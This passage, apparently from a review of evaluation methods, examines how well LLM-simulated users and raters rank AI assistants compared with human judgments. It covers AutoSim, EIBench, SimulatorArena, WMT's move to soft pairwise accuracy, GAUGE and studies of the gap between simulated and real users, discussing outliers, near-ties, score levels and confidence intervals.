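Later studies of simulated users also resample over systems. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, apply this method to a simulated user of conversational search engines. They built twelve search systems and tested them on 176 turns from the 2023 edition of iKAT, a yearly evaluation of conversational search. A language model playing the user rated its satisfaction with the top five passages from each system.

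The human reference consists of relevance judgments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), not ratings by people who had used the systems. The researchers converted these judgments into a score that rewards relevant passages near the top of the list. Kendall's τ between the simulator's ranking and the human reference ranking was 0.66, so the two agreed on the order of about 55 of the 66 pairs of systems. Including passages that nobody had judged lowered τ to 0.50.

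Several checks of the 0.66 give very different impressions of its certainty:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Scoring the same systems five times | average of 0.72, standard deviation of 0.01 |
| Leaving out one system at a time | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Resampling the twelve systems | 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.90 |

Repeated scoring shows that the language model gives stable answers, and leaving out one system shows that no single system produces the agreement. Only resampling estimates how the agreement might vary with another set of systems, and it gives an interval of 65% to 95% of pairs in the correct order. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the twelve systems are not independent examples. The researchers assembled them from the same few parts, such as two basic search methods and an optional step that reorders the results.

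Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked separately at the six systems closest in quality. In the 2023 data, τ fell to 0.33, with 10 of 15 pairs in the same order, which a random order could easily produce (p = 0.47). In the 2024 data, τ was 0.87 for the six closest systems, with 14 of 15 pairs in the same order, and 0.91 for all twelve. They conclude that the simulator's ability to separate similar systems varies by year. Some of that variation may be chance, since there were only 15 pairs each time.

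A respectable overall correlation can also hide a serious error about one system, which would mislead a developer considering that system. When the researchers added two search runs by iKAT's organizers, τ was almost unchanged at 0.65. But the simulator ranked one of these runs tenth of fourteen, while the NIST judgments ranked it third.

AutoSim's ranking test mainly measures the rater. Removing the description of the simulated person didn't reduce agreement, which was 0.72 with the description and 0.79 without it when the researchers repeated the scoring. A language model that judges relevance well can rank search systems without behaving like any particular user.

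### EIBench: simulators that agree with each other

A second simulator may not be a substitute for more human data. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had both a second simulator and human data, and its pool of assistants was larger than SimulatorArena's. It tested 15 language models in 213 emotional situations, such as comforting someone who has lost a job or refusing a refund to an angry customer.

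The simulated user also rates the assistant. After each reply, it updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. Each situation has starting, success and failure values. If anger starts at 80 and ends at 60, and the success value is 40, the assistant scores +0.5 for emotion because anger fell halfway to the success value. The final score is the average of the emotion and relationship scores.

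Zhu and colleagues ran the benchmark with two simulators, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the human reference ranking, 42 annotators played the user, talked to two anonymous models side by side, and chose the better one. The researchers used 4,416 such choices to rank the models by Elo rating, the system used in chess.

| Rankings compared | Models | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 0.93 |
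| Qwen3-Max and people | 14 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and people | 14 | 0.70 |

The number of models varies because the researchers left out any model that had served as its own simulator. A model can rank much higher when it also plays the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. People ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro ninth and Qwen3-Max eighth.

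The simulators also shared errors that a comparison between them can't reveal. Both ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, while people ranked it fourth. People's two favorites were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One simulator ranked them fourth and eighth, and the other ranked them fifth and tenth. After reading sampled dialogues, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people liked Gemini's habit of speaking as if it and the user were facing the problem together. If both simulators undervalue this habit, they will agree with each other while misjudging what people prefer.

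Zhu and colleagues cite Qwen3-Max's higher correlation with people as support for using it as their main simulator. This evidence is weak because the two simulators' intervals overlap widely. With the larger adjustment for ranks, the approximate intervals are 0.44 to 0.95 for Qwen3-Max and 0.20 to 0.91 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The human ranking is also uncertain. The models in eighth to twelfth place are within 16 Elo points of each other, so the eighth would be expected to beat the twelfth only about 52% of the time.

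### Adding systems whose order is known

If human ratings are too expensive for a large pool, an evaluator can add systems whose order is known in advance. Labhishetty and Zhai proposed this in *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (2021). A *tester* is a set of systems with an expected order, such as a search engine and a copy with an important part removed. A simulator passes if it gives the better system the higher score. Its success rate is the share of search topics on which it passes.

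The method needs no new human data and can be adapted to conversation. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), Sun and colleagues built testers for conversational recommenders by varying how much of the dialogue the system could see, how well it could retrieve items, or how much training data it had. A developer of tutoring assistants could compare a tutor that sees the whole conversation with the same tutor when it sees only the latest message.

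But the expected order may be wrong. *Models and Evaluation of User Simulation in Information Retrieval* (Labhishetty, 2023) tried six testers on four simulated searchers, using 47 topics. The table gives the success rates for four of the testers.

| Expected better system | Careful searcher, ideal clicks | Careful searcher, some wrong clicks | One-word queries | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
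| Uses earlier queries | 0.766 | 0.745 | 0.809 | 0.021 |
| Uses earlier clicks | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.638 | 0.021 |
| Counts how often a word appears in a document | 0.340 | 0.383 | 0.362 | 0.000 |
| Gives rare words more weight | 0.532 | 0.426 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The testers based on earlier queries and clicks separated the random user from the others. With the other two testers, even the careful searchers failed about half the time or more, which Labhishetty hadn't expected. The zeros for rare words occur because, in a one-word query, the weight for rarity multiplies every document's score by the same number, so both systems return the same list and tie. A tie counts as a failure, although it doesn't show whether the simulator can recognize a better list.

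Labhishetty's solution is to estimate the reliability of simulators and testers together. With $F(S,T)$ as the success rate of simulator $S$ on tester $T$, the two reliabilities are

$$R(S)=\frac{\sum_T F(S,T)\,R(T)}{\sum_T R(T)}, \qquad R(T)=\frac{\sum_S F(S,T)\,R(S)}{\sum_S R(S)}.$$

The calculation starts by treating every tester as fully reliable and alternates between the two formulas until the values settle. A simulator's reliability rises when it passes reliable testers, and a tester's rises when reliable simulators pass it. The careful searcher with ideal clicks ended with a reliability of 0.71 and the random user with 0.01. The two questionable testers ended at 0.36 and 0.33, and the other four between 0.67 and 0.77.

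This procedure rewards consensus, even when the consensus is wrong. Suppose a tester compared an assistant that speaks to users as a partner with one that speaks as an outside helper, and people preferred the partner. The two EIBench simulators might both fail this test, and the algorithm would then label the tester unreliable instead of the simulators. Labhishetty also tried another formula, which was even more sensitive to the majority. With 50 copies of the random user in the test, that formula gave the copies the highest reliability, 0.98. Labhishetty suggests running some testers with real users and using those results as a starting point, which would tie the consensus to human judgments.

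Mixing testers with ordinary assistants also has a drawback, because large, obvious differences in quality inflate the correlation. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi created ten artificial search systems by adding different amounts of random noise to the correct relevance scores. Three simulators that took relevance into account reached a τ of at least 0.77 on all four datasets, so none of them ordered more than five of the 45 pairs of systems wrongly on any of them. A simulator that clicked according to position alone scored between −0.11 and 0.20. This pool was enough to identify the useless simulator, but its systems differed so clearly in quality that the results are weak evidence of how the other three would handle systems closer in quality.

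Suppose SimulatorArena had added three deliberately damaged tutors, and both people and the interaction-style simulator had ranked them last, in the same order. The simulator would still get the same five pairs wrong, but out of 66 pairs instead of 36. Its τ would rise from 0.72 to 0.85 and its ρ from 0.88 to 0.95, even though it ranked the original nine tutors no better. With the same three tutors ranked last, even a simulator that ordered the original nine at random would have an average τ of 0.45.

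In EIBench, people and both simulators ranked the two smallest Qwen3 models last. Without these two models, the correlation with people falls from 0.82 to 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and from 0.70 to 0.52 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Deutsch and colleagues found the same problem in summarization. New systems typically improved on earlier ones by about half a ROUGE point, but ROUGE's ranking of systems that close together had almost no relation to human judges' ranking. Evaluators can still use testers to reject simulators that miss obvious differences, as long as they report those results separately and calculate the correlation only over the assistants they might choose.

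## Outliers and near-equal assistants

In tutoring, all three correlation coefficients show close agreement between people and simulators about the nine assistants. In document writing, Pearson's r for the interaction ratings ranges from 0.86 to 0.96 across the eleven simulators that Dou and colleagues tested, but Spearman's ρ ranges from 0.17 to 0.47. The table shows both coefficients before and after averaging across each assistant's three document types.

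| Simulator | r, 27 cells | r, 9 assistants | ρ, 27 cells | ρ, 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.263 | 0.267 |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.545 | 0.217 |
| Length control | 0.923 | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.367 |
| Profile: preferences | 0.887 | 0.930 | 0.613 | 0.183 |
| Profile: writing style | 0.849 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.183 |
| Profile: interaction style | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.605 | 0.167 |
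| Full profile | 0.881 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.367 |
| Preferences with length control | 0.921 | 0.960 | 0.700 | 0.267 |
| Writing style with length control | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.619 | 0.243 |
| Interaction style with length control | 0.879 | 0.955 | 0.642 | 0.471 |
| Full profile with length control | 0.842 | 0.930 | 0.637 | 0.237 |

The interaction-style profile has an r of 0.912 over the nine assistants, but its Kendall's τ is only 0.056. Ignoring ties, it ordered 19 of the 36 pairs correctly and 17 wrongly, barely better than chance.

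### Two weak assistants and seven near-ties

The participants' average interaction ratings explain the contradiction. Seven of the nine assistants are within 0.37 points of each other, from 8.82 for Llama 3.1 70B to 8.45 for GPT-4o. Phi-3 small, at 7.45, is one point below GPT-4o, and Phi-3 medium, at 5.92, is about 1.5 points lower still.

Pearson's r depends on squared distances from the average, so the two Phi-3 models largely determine it. Differences among the other seven models make up less than 2% of the total variation in the nine averages. A simulator that gave those seven identical scores and gave the Phi-3 models the same scores people did would have an r of 0.99.

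Spearman's ρ gives the seven much more influence, because it treats the step from 8.45 to 8.47 the same as the step from 5.92 to 7.45. If a simulator ranked the two Phi-3 models last, in the right order, and shuffled the other seven at random, its ρ would average 0.53. About 95% of the shuffles would give a value between 0.17 and 0.90.

The order of the seven assistants in the human ratings may be due mostly to chance. If seven assistants were equally good and single ratings had a standard deviation of just one point, the highest and lowest averages, with 51 ratings each, would typically differ by 0.38 points by chance alone. That is about as much as the averages of these seven differ.

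However, near-ties don't necessarily make ρ low. Participants also rated the finished documents, and the same seven assistants' average ratings are even closer there, from 8.20 to 8.53. Yet the simulators' ρ for document quality ranges from 0.57 to 0.90. All eleven values are above the 0.53 expected from shuffling, while all eleven for the interaction are below it.

This could mean that the simulated conversations reproduce people's judgement of documents better than their judgement of interactions. But the eleven simulators share one set of human ratings and one rater, so their values don't count as eleven separate results. A chance change in the human order would move all of them in the same direction.

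### The effect of removing one assistant

A smaller example shows how much one weak assistant can contribute to measured agreement. Dou and colleagues later tested 18 assistants on 51 document topics, with Gemini 2.0 Flash playing the user, given full user profiles. The next table gives the interaction averages for seven assistants that also have human ratings.

| Assistant | Human average | Simulated average | Human rank | Simulated rank |
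|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.67 | 8.82 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.63 | 8.98 | 2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.53 | 9.04 | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 8.49 | 8.98 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.47 | 9.06 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.45 | 9.02 | 6 | 3 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.92 | 5.57 | 7 | 7 |

For all seven, Pearson's r is

$$r = \frac{7.63}{\sqrt{5.92 \times 10.02}} \approx 0.99.$$

Phi-3 medium contributes 6.57 of the 7.63 in the numerator of r. Without it, r falls from 0.99 to −0.79, and Spearman's ρ, which is computed on the ranks, falls from −0.04 to −0.67.

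The negative values don't prove that the simulator reverses people's preferences. A random order of six assistants would produce a ρ at least this far from zero roughly one time in six. The two sets of averages also come from different conditions. Participants chose their own topics, whereas every assistant in the later test received the same set of topics. People rated the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the later test used the November 2024 version. The example does show that r can be 0.99 even when the simulator and people don't agree at all about the six assistants that a developer might reasonably choose.

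### Why merging document types lowers rank agreement

Averaging each assistant's three cells raises Pearson's r for all eleven simulators but lowers Spearman's ρ for ten of them, in several cases by more than 0.4. The fall in ρ is unexpected, because averaging removes noise and so should raise agreement.

The two weak assistants can't explain the fall, because they make up the same share of the data at both levels (2 of the 9 assistants and 6 of the 27 cells). If people and the simulator both ranked the Phi-3 cells last, and the simulator ranked the other 21 at random, ρ would again average about 0.53. The difference between the levels must therefore come from the order of the stronger assistants' cells.

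Document type is one possible cause, because ρ across the 21 cells would rise if simulated and real users both preferred emails to stories. Every assistant has 17 conversations of each type, so merging each assistant's cells removes this effect. ρ then depends on the order of seven nearly equal averages, and chance has a large influence on that order.

Near-ties alone explain why ρ over nine assistants can take almost any value, but they don't explain why ρ over the cells exceeds 0.53. Chance could account for much of that excess. If the Phi-3 cells were ranked last and the rest shuffled, about 95% of the ρ values would lie between 0.32 and 0.73, and about 4% would reach the 0.707 found with length control. The study's headline result of 0.70 for document writing is therefore only modest evidence that simulators can distinguish the stronger assistants, even within one document type.

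Dou and colleagues released their conversations and ratings, so other researchers could tell these explanations apart by centering the scores within each document type and recalculating ρ. If ρ fell toward 0.53, that would suggest that document type produced the extra agreement.

### How machine translation researchers dealt with outliers

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has faced both problems since it began comparing automatic metrics with human judgements in 2007. It first used Spearman's ρ, which penalises a metric as much for swapping two nearly identical systems as for swapping two very different ones. In 2014, it switched to Pearson's r, which takes the size of the differences into account but is sensitive to outliers.

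*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) measured how sensitive correlation is to outliers, using the human and automatic scores from WMT's 2019 comparison of translation systems. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, had a correlation of r = 0.92 with human scores across 22 English-to-German systems. Without two unusually weak systems, r dropped to −0.01.

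They identify outliers from the human scores $s$ alone:

$$z = \frac{s-\operatorname{median}(s)}{1.483\times\operatorname{median}\left(|s-\operatorname{median}(s)|\right)}.$$

A system is an outlier if $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The formula uses medians because an extreme system would pull the mean toward itself and inflate the standard deviation. It excludes the metric's scores because a system that stands out when the metric is compared with people may be one the metric scored wrongly, and removing it would hide the error.

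In SimulatorArena's document task, the median human rating is 8.49 and the denominator of $z$ is 0.21. The rule removes Phi-3 medium ($z$ = −12.4) and Phi-3 small ($z$ = −5.0). The highest-rated assistant, Llama 3.1 70B, has a $z$ of only 1.6. In tutoring, where the averages are spread more evenly, the rule removes no assistant.

Removing outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. In the Gujarati-to-English data, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a high score, and r was −0.57 with that system included and 0.82 without it. A developer relying on the metric might have chosen the poor system, so the correlation with outliers included is important too. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating r, but acknowledge that reporting only the result without them isn't ideal.

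Mathur and colleagues also tested whether metrics are worse at comparing excellent systems, as earlier results had suggested. They calculated r for four systems at a time, starting with the four worst and moving up the human ranking one place at a time. For German to English, the widely used metric BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human judgments for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups share three systems. They conclude that correlations over a few similar systems are too unstable to show whether system quality affects how well metrics work. A low ρ over seven similar writing assistants is weak evidence for the same reason.

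### From pairwise accuracy to soft pairwise accuracy

In 2021, WMT changed its measure again, to pairwise accuracy. This is the share of pairs of systems that a metric puts in the same order as people do, so it contains the same information as Kendall's τ. A very weak system can no longer dominate the result by scoring far below the others.

Outliers still make some pairs easy to order. In SimulatorArena's document task, 15 of the 36 pairs include at least one Phi-3 model. A simulator that ordered those 15 correctly and guessed the other 21 would average 71% accuracy. Pairwise accuracy also gives pairs that people can barely separate as much weight as any other, which is the fault that led WMT to abandon Spearman's ρ.

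Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, addressed this with **soft pairwise accuracy** (SPA). It compares how confidently people and the metric prefer one system to another:

$$\mathrm{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of systems, $p^h_{ij}$ is a p-value for the hypothesis that system $i$ is better than system $j$ according to people, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the same for the metric. The researchers calculate each p-value by repeatedly swapping scores between the two systems at random and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means $i$ is clearly better, a value near 1 means $j$ is, and 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable.

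The following invented pairs show how the scoring differs when the metric is a simulated user with a rater:

| People's p | Simulator's p | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the third row, ratings from people and from the simulator both show almost no difference between the assistants, so the simulator gets nearly full credit under SPA even though the averages are in opposite orders. In the fourth row, the simulator's ratings favor the same assistant as people's ratings do, but it loses credit because its ratings make that assistant's lead look far too certain.

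SPA also separates metrics that pairwise accuracy leaves tied. In one comparison of 21 metrics over 14 translation systems, pairwise accuracy produced only 11 different values, while SPA gave each metric its own. Across six datasets, SPA increased the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average. SPA's results also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the systems.

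WMT's 2023 comparison combined pairwise accuracy with Pearson's r, a choice that *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) questioned, especially at the system level. The organizers dropped Pearson's r in 2024, made SPA the official system-level measure and kept it in 2025. SPA is also the main measure in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), and *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) applies it to speech translation systems.

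SPA can penalize a simulator for having more data than the human study. In translation, people and metrics usually score the same sentences, but a developer can generate 10,000 simulated conversations and afford only 50 human ones. With so many simulated conversations, even a trivial difference between two assistants gives a p-value near 0 or 1. If the human p-value stays near 0.5, the simulator loses about half its credit for that pair. Calculating both p-values from equal numbers of conversations avoids this penalty.

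A small human study causes the opposite problem. If there are too few human ratings to separate any of the assistants, the p-values from those ratings will all be near 0.5, and a simulator that can't separate the assistants either will score well. A high SPA is informative only if people found clear differences between at least some of the assistants.

### GAUGE: errors on close and distant pairs

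Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured directly how errors depend on the gap between assistants. They tested 25 configurations from six providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These consist of 12 models at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's replies are, and one model at a single setting. (Bodhwani and colleagues give the number of models as 14, but their results list 13.)

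The configurations acted as customer-service assistants in τ²-bench, a benchmark with 114 retail and 50 airline tasks, such as changing an order or a booking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript, including the assistant's use of software tools, and scored it from 1 to 7 for service quality, compliance with company policy and whether the assistant solved the problem. The comparison used about 3,700 conversations.

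The reference is the share of tasks that the assistant completed, not human ratings. Software checks whether the shop's or airline's database ended in the correct state, and for some retail tasks a language model also checks a statement. Success rates ranged from 28% to 87%.

Across the 25 configurations, Opus 4.8's average scores correlated with the success rates at ρ = 0.94. Bodhwani and colleagues then divided the pairs by the difference in success rate, leaving out two exact ties:

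| Difference in success rate | Pairs | Pairs where the rater preferred the worse assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 percentage points | 87 | 27 (31.0%) |
| 10 points or more | 211 | 2 (0.9%) |

Of the 29 mistakes, 27 were on close pairs. When the difference was under 5 points, the error rate was 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Close pairs make up 30% of all pairs, but 55% of pairs within the better half of the configurations, where the choice matters most.

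The 31% error rate on close pairs is uncertain because the same few models appear in many pairs. When Bodhwani and colleagues resampled whole models, keeping each model's two temperature settings together, the 95% interval ran from 11.6% to 50.0%. The rater may be right on nearly nine close pairs in ten, or may do no better than chance. Even at the lower limit, its error rate on close pairs is about twelve times its error rate on wide pairs.

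Changing the rater didn't solve the problem. Four different raters had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 over all 25 configurations, but only 0.25 to 0.51 over the 11 most successful ones, where none differed significantly from zero. Averaging the four raters' scores did no better on close pairs than the best single rater.

The few mistakes on pairs of assistants with a wide gap between them can still be serious. Opus 4.8 ranked GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.6, both at a temperature of 0.7, although GPT-5.4 completed 74% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 87%, the highest rate in the study.

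Some of the apparent errors on close pairs may be errors in the reference. The success rates of the better configurations have standard errors of about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily reverse with another set of conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation because different raters made mistakes on different pairs. Of the 60 close pairs that at least one of five sets of scores got wrong, only four were wrong in all five. But raters should also split when two assistants really are equal, so this pattern doesn't rule out errors in the reference.

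GAUGE also tests the rater more than the simulated customer, since the success rates come from the same simulated conversations that the rater scored. When GPT-5.4 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the correlation was almost unchanged at 0.93, so the result doesn't depend on one simulator. But no real customers took part, and their conversations might have put the assistants in a different order. The study's results were much less reassuring on whether satisfied customers' tasks were actually completed.

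Agreement among close systems can also fall outside customer service. AutoSim's τ fell sharply for its six closest search systems in one year's data, but not in the next year's.

### Reporting agreement by the size of the gap

A validation study can avoid much of this confusion by reporting agreement separately for small, medium and large differences in the human ratings. For SimulatorArena's interaction ratings, the 36 pairs in each task divide as follows:

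| Difference between human averages | Tutoring pairs | Document-writing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.4 points | 7 | 21 |
| 0.4 to just under 1 point | 9 | 0 |
| 1 point or more | 20 | 15 |

The document task has no pairs in the middle row. It can show whether a simulator recognises a very weak assistant and what happens when assistants are almost tied, but not what happens at a difference of, say, 0.7 points. Tutoring has pairs of all three kinds, so its correlations are easier to interpret. The least accurate tutoring simulator got only six pairs wrong, so all its mistakes could be among the seven closest pairs.

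A validation study should report correlations both with and without extreme assistants, which it should identify with a rule based only on human ratings, such as the median-based one. The full pool shows whether the simulator makes gross mistakes, and the reduced pool shows how it rates the assistants that remain plausible choices. When very few assistants are left, comparisons between individual pairs of assistants, with confidence intervals, are more useful than another correlation.

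Ties need their own category. The simulator misses a difference if it shows none when people clearly prefer one assistant, and it gives a false alarm if it shows a clear winner when people find no difference. If the simulator and people rank two assistants in a different order, but both differences are within the margin of error, that is neither a miss nor a false alarm. Allowing the rater to declare a tie also made it more reliable in GAUGE. When Bodhwani and colleagues left close pairs unranked if the difference in scores was within its sampling error, the error rate on the remaining close pairs fell from 31% to 14.8%, but the rater gave no answer for more than half of the close pairs.

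Finding no difference between two assistants doesn't prove they are equal, especially in a small study. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which roughly fits the disagreement between SimulatorArena's writers, a study would need about 660 human conversations per assistant to detect a true difference of 0.2 points four times out of five. At $6.50 per conversation, that would cost more than $4,000 per assistant. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance the smallest difference that matters to them, and call two assistants tied only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

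## What agreement in ranking does not show: score levels and task success

A developer can use a correct ranking to identify the best assistant, but not to determine how good it is or whether its users achieved their goals. Correlations can't show how good an assistant is because their formulas ignore the overall level of the scores.

### How errors in level affect order

Pearson's r subtracts the average from each score, so a constant error $b$ in every simulated score $y_i$ cancels:

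$$(y_i+b)-(\bar y+b)=y_i-\bar y.$$

The ranks don't change either, so a simulator could overstate every success rate by 30 points without affecting any of the three correlation coefficients.

Order suffers only when the error differs between assistants. If people give two assistants the scores $x_1 > x_2$ and the simulated scores contain the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the simulated gap is

$$y_1-y_2=(x_1-x_2)+(e_1-e_2).$$

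A simulator reverses the order of two assistants when its error for the second exceeds its error for the first by more than the true gap between them, that is, when $e_2-e_1 > x_1-x_2$. Suppose two assistants succeed with 70% and 65% of real users. A simulator that adds 10 points to both reports 80% and 75%, which preserves the order. One that adds 10 points to the first and 17 to the second reports 80% and 82%, and the developer picks the wrong assistant.

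A simulator's errors can easily differ between assistants. A simulated user who states every detail in the first message helps an assistant that forgets to ask questions much more than one that asks good questions. Scores also have a maximum, so a lenient simulator tends to shrink the gaps among the best assistants. For example, an assistant that already succeeds 95% of the time can't gain another 10 percentage points.

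The average squared difference between human and simulated scores splits into three parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2=(\bar x-\bar y)^2+(s_x-s_y)^2+2s_xs_y(1-r).$$

The first part is the error in average level, and the second is the error in spread, where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations (computed by dividing by $n$). Only the third part depends on Pearson's r. For the five invented assistants A to E, whose simulated scores were a point too high on average, the total is 1.016, of which the error in level contributes 1 and the imperfect correlation contributes 0.016.

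Real scores show the same separation. Dou and colleagues later tested 18 assistants with GPT-4o as the student, given interaction-style profiles. Seven of those assistants also have human ratings for tutoring:

| Assistant | People | Simulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | +0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | +1.00 |
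| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | +0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | −0.22 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | +0.68 |

The seven assistants are in the same order in both columns, so ρ and τ are 1. But a developer deciding whether GPT-4o is worth its higher price over GPT-4o mini would see a gap of 0.28 points in the simulated users' ratings, while people's ratings differ by 0.85. Some of the differences between the columns arise because the two tests used different problems and the second used a newer version of GPT-4o.

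### The same customer-service tasks with people and with simulators

The largest comparison of score levels is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They collected three human conversations per task, each from a different group of participants, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The assistant was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

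They summarise each simulator's resemblance to people in an index from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})\big).$$

The four $D$ terms cover communication style and how the user releases information, handles uncertainty and questions, and reacts to errors. Each is the average of several similarity scores of the form $100\times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$, where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ the human one. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's contained a polite phrase, so the similarity is 48. ECE measures the error in success rates, and MAE is the average error in the ratings given after the conversation.

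People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and the worst scored 46.9. Communication style was the weakest area, where no simulator scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

For a developer, the success rates matter more than the index. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behavior, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the role instructions. A company that required a 75% success rate for launch would have approved GPT-5.2 if it had tested with the simulators that produced the highest rates, even though the assistant fell more than 11 points short of that threshold with people.

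The conversations suggest why. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode in a sentence fragment, got an error, and then tried a user ID. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in full sentences and finished in three.

#### Measuring the error by difficulty

An overall success rate can be right by accident, if a simulator is too successful on some tasks and not successful enough on others. Zhou and colleagues therefore sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate an *expected calibration error*:

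$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|.$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks at level $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ values are the success rates with simulated and real users. Because the formula takes absolute values, differences in opposite directions don't cancel, so random variation gives even two groups of people a positive ECE, which was 0.081 here. The median for the simulators was 0.123. Three were within 0.01 of the human figure, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.339.

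#### Ratings that are too generous

The participants also filled in a survey, and Zhou and colleagues had language models answer the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1, the model they examined most closely, rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, or 55% of the scale's range. Its overall score was higher than people's by 18% of the range, or about 0.7 points out of five. However, it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded.

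If GPT-5.1 overrated every assistant by the same amount, its ranking of them would not change. The study can't show whether it does, because people talked only to GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues repeated five of the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, but collected no new human conversations. The results therefore show that score levels are wrong for one assistant, but not whether the error varies enough between assistants to change their ranking.

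### Different simulators, difficulties and speakers

Seshadri and colleagues also tested only one assistant, GPT-4o, so their criticism of simulated users doesn't contradict SimulatorArena's high correlations. A simulator could have every fault they found and still rank nine assistants correctly.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o was the assistant on all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, and only the model that played the customer changed. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with another copy of GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two versions of Sonnet gave results nearly 9 points apart for the same assistant, so success rates from different simulators shouldn't appear in one ranking.

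The human comparison used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o had attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and the level was the number of successes, from none to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each.

With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with an average of 50% in the simulated runs. The differences were larger when tasks were grouped by how many of their five simulated runs succeeded. On tasks where none did, GPT-4o succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where three did, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average gap over the six groups, weighted by the number of human conversations, was 15.1 points.

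Chance probably explains part of the result for the hardest tasks. A task that the simulated customer would complete 30% of the time in the long run still has about a one-in-six chance of failing all five runs and being counted as impossible. If the tasks' long-run rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those with no successes in five runs would have an average rate of 14%, so a second set of simulated runs would also have shown a higher success rate than the first. The same calculation gives 57% for tasks with three successes, so chance can't account for the drop to 39.0%. A repeat of the study could avoid this problem by using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to measure the simulated success rate.

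#### Differences between groups

The size of the error also depended on who the simulator was supposed to represent:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

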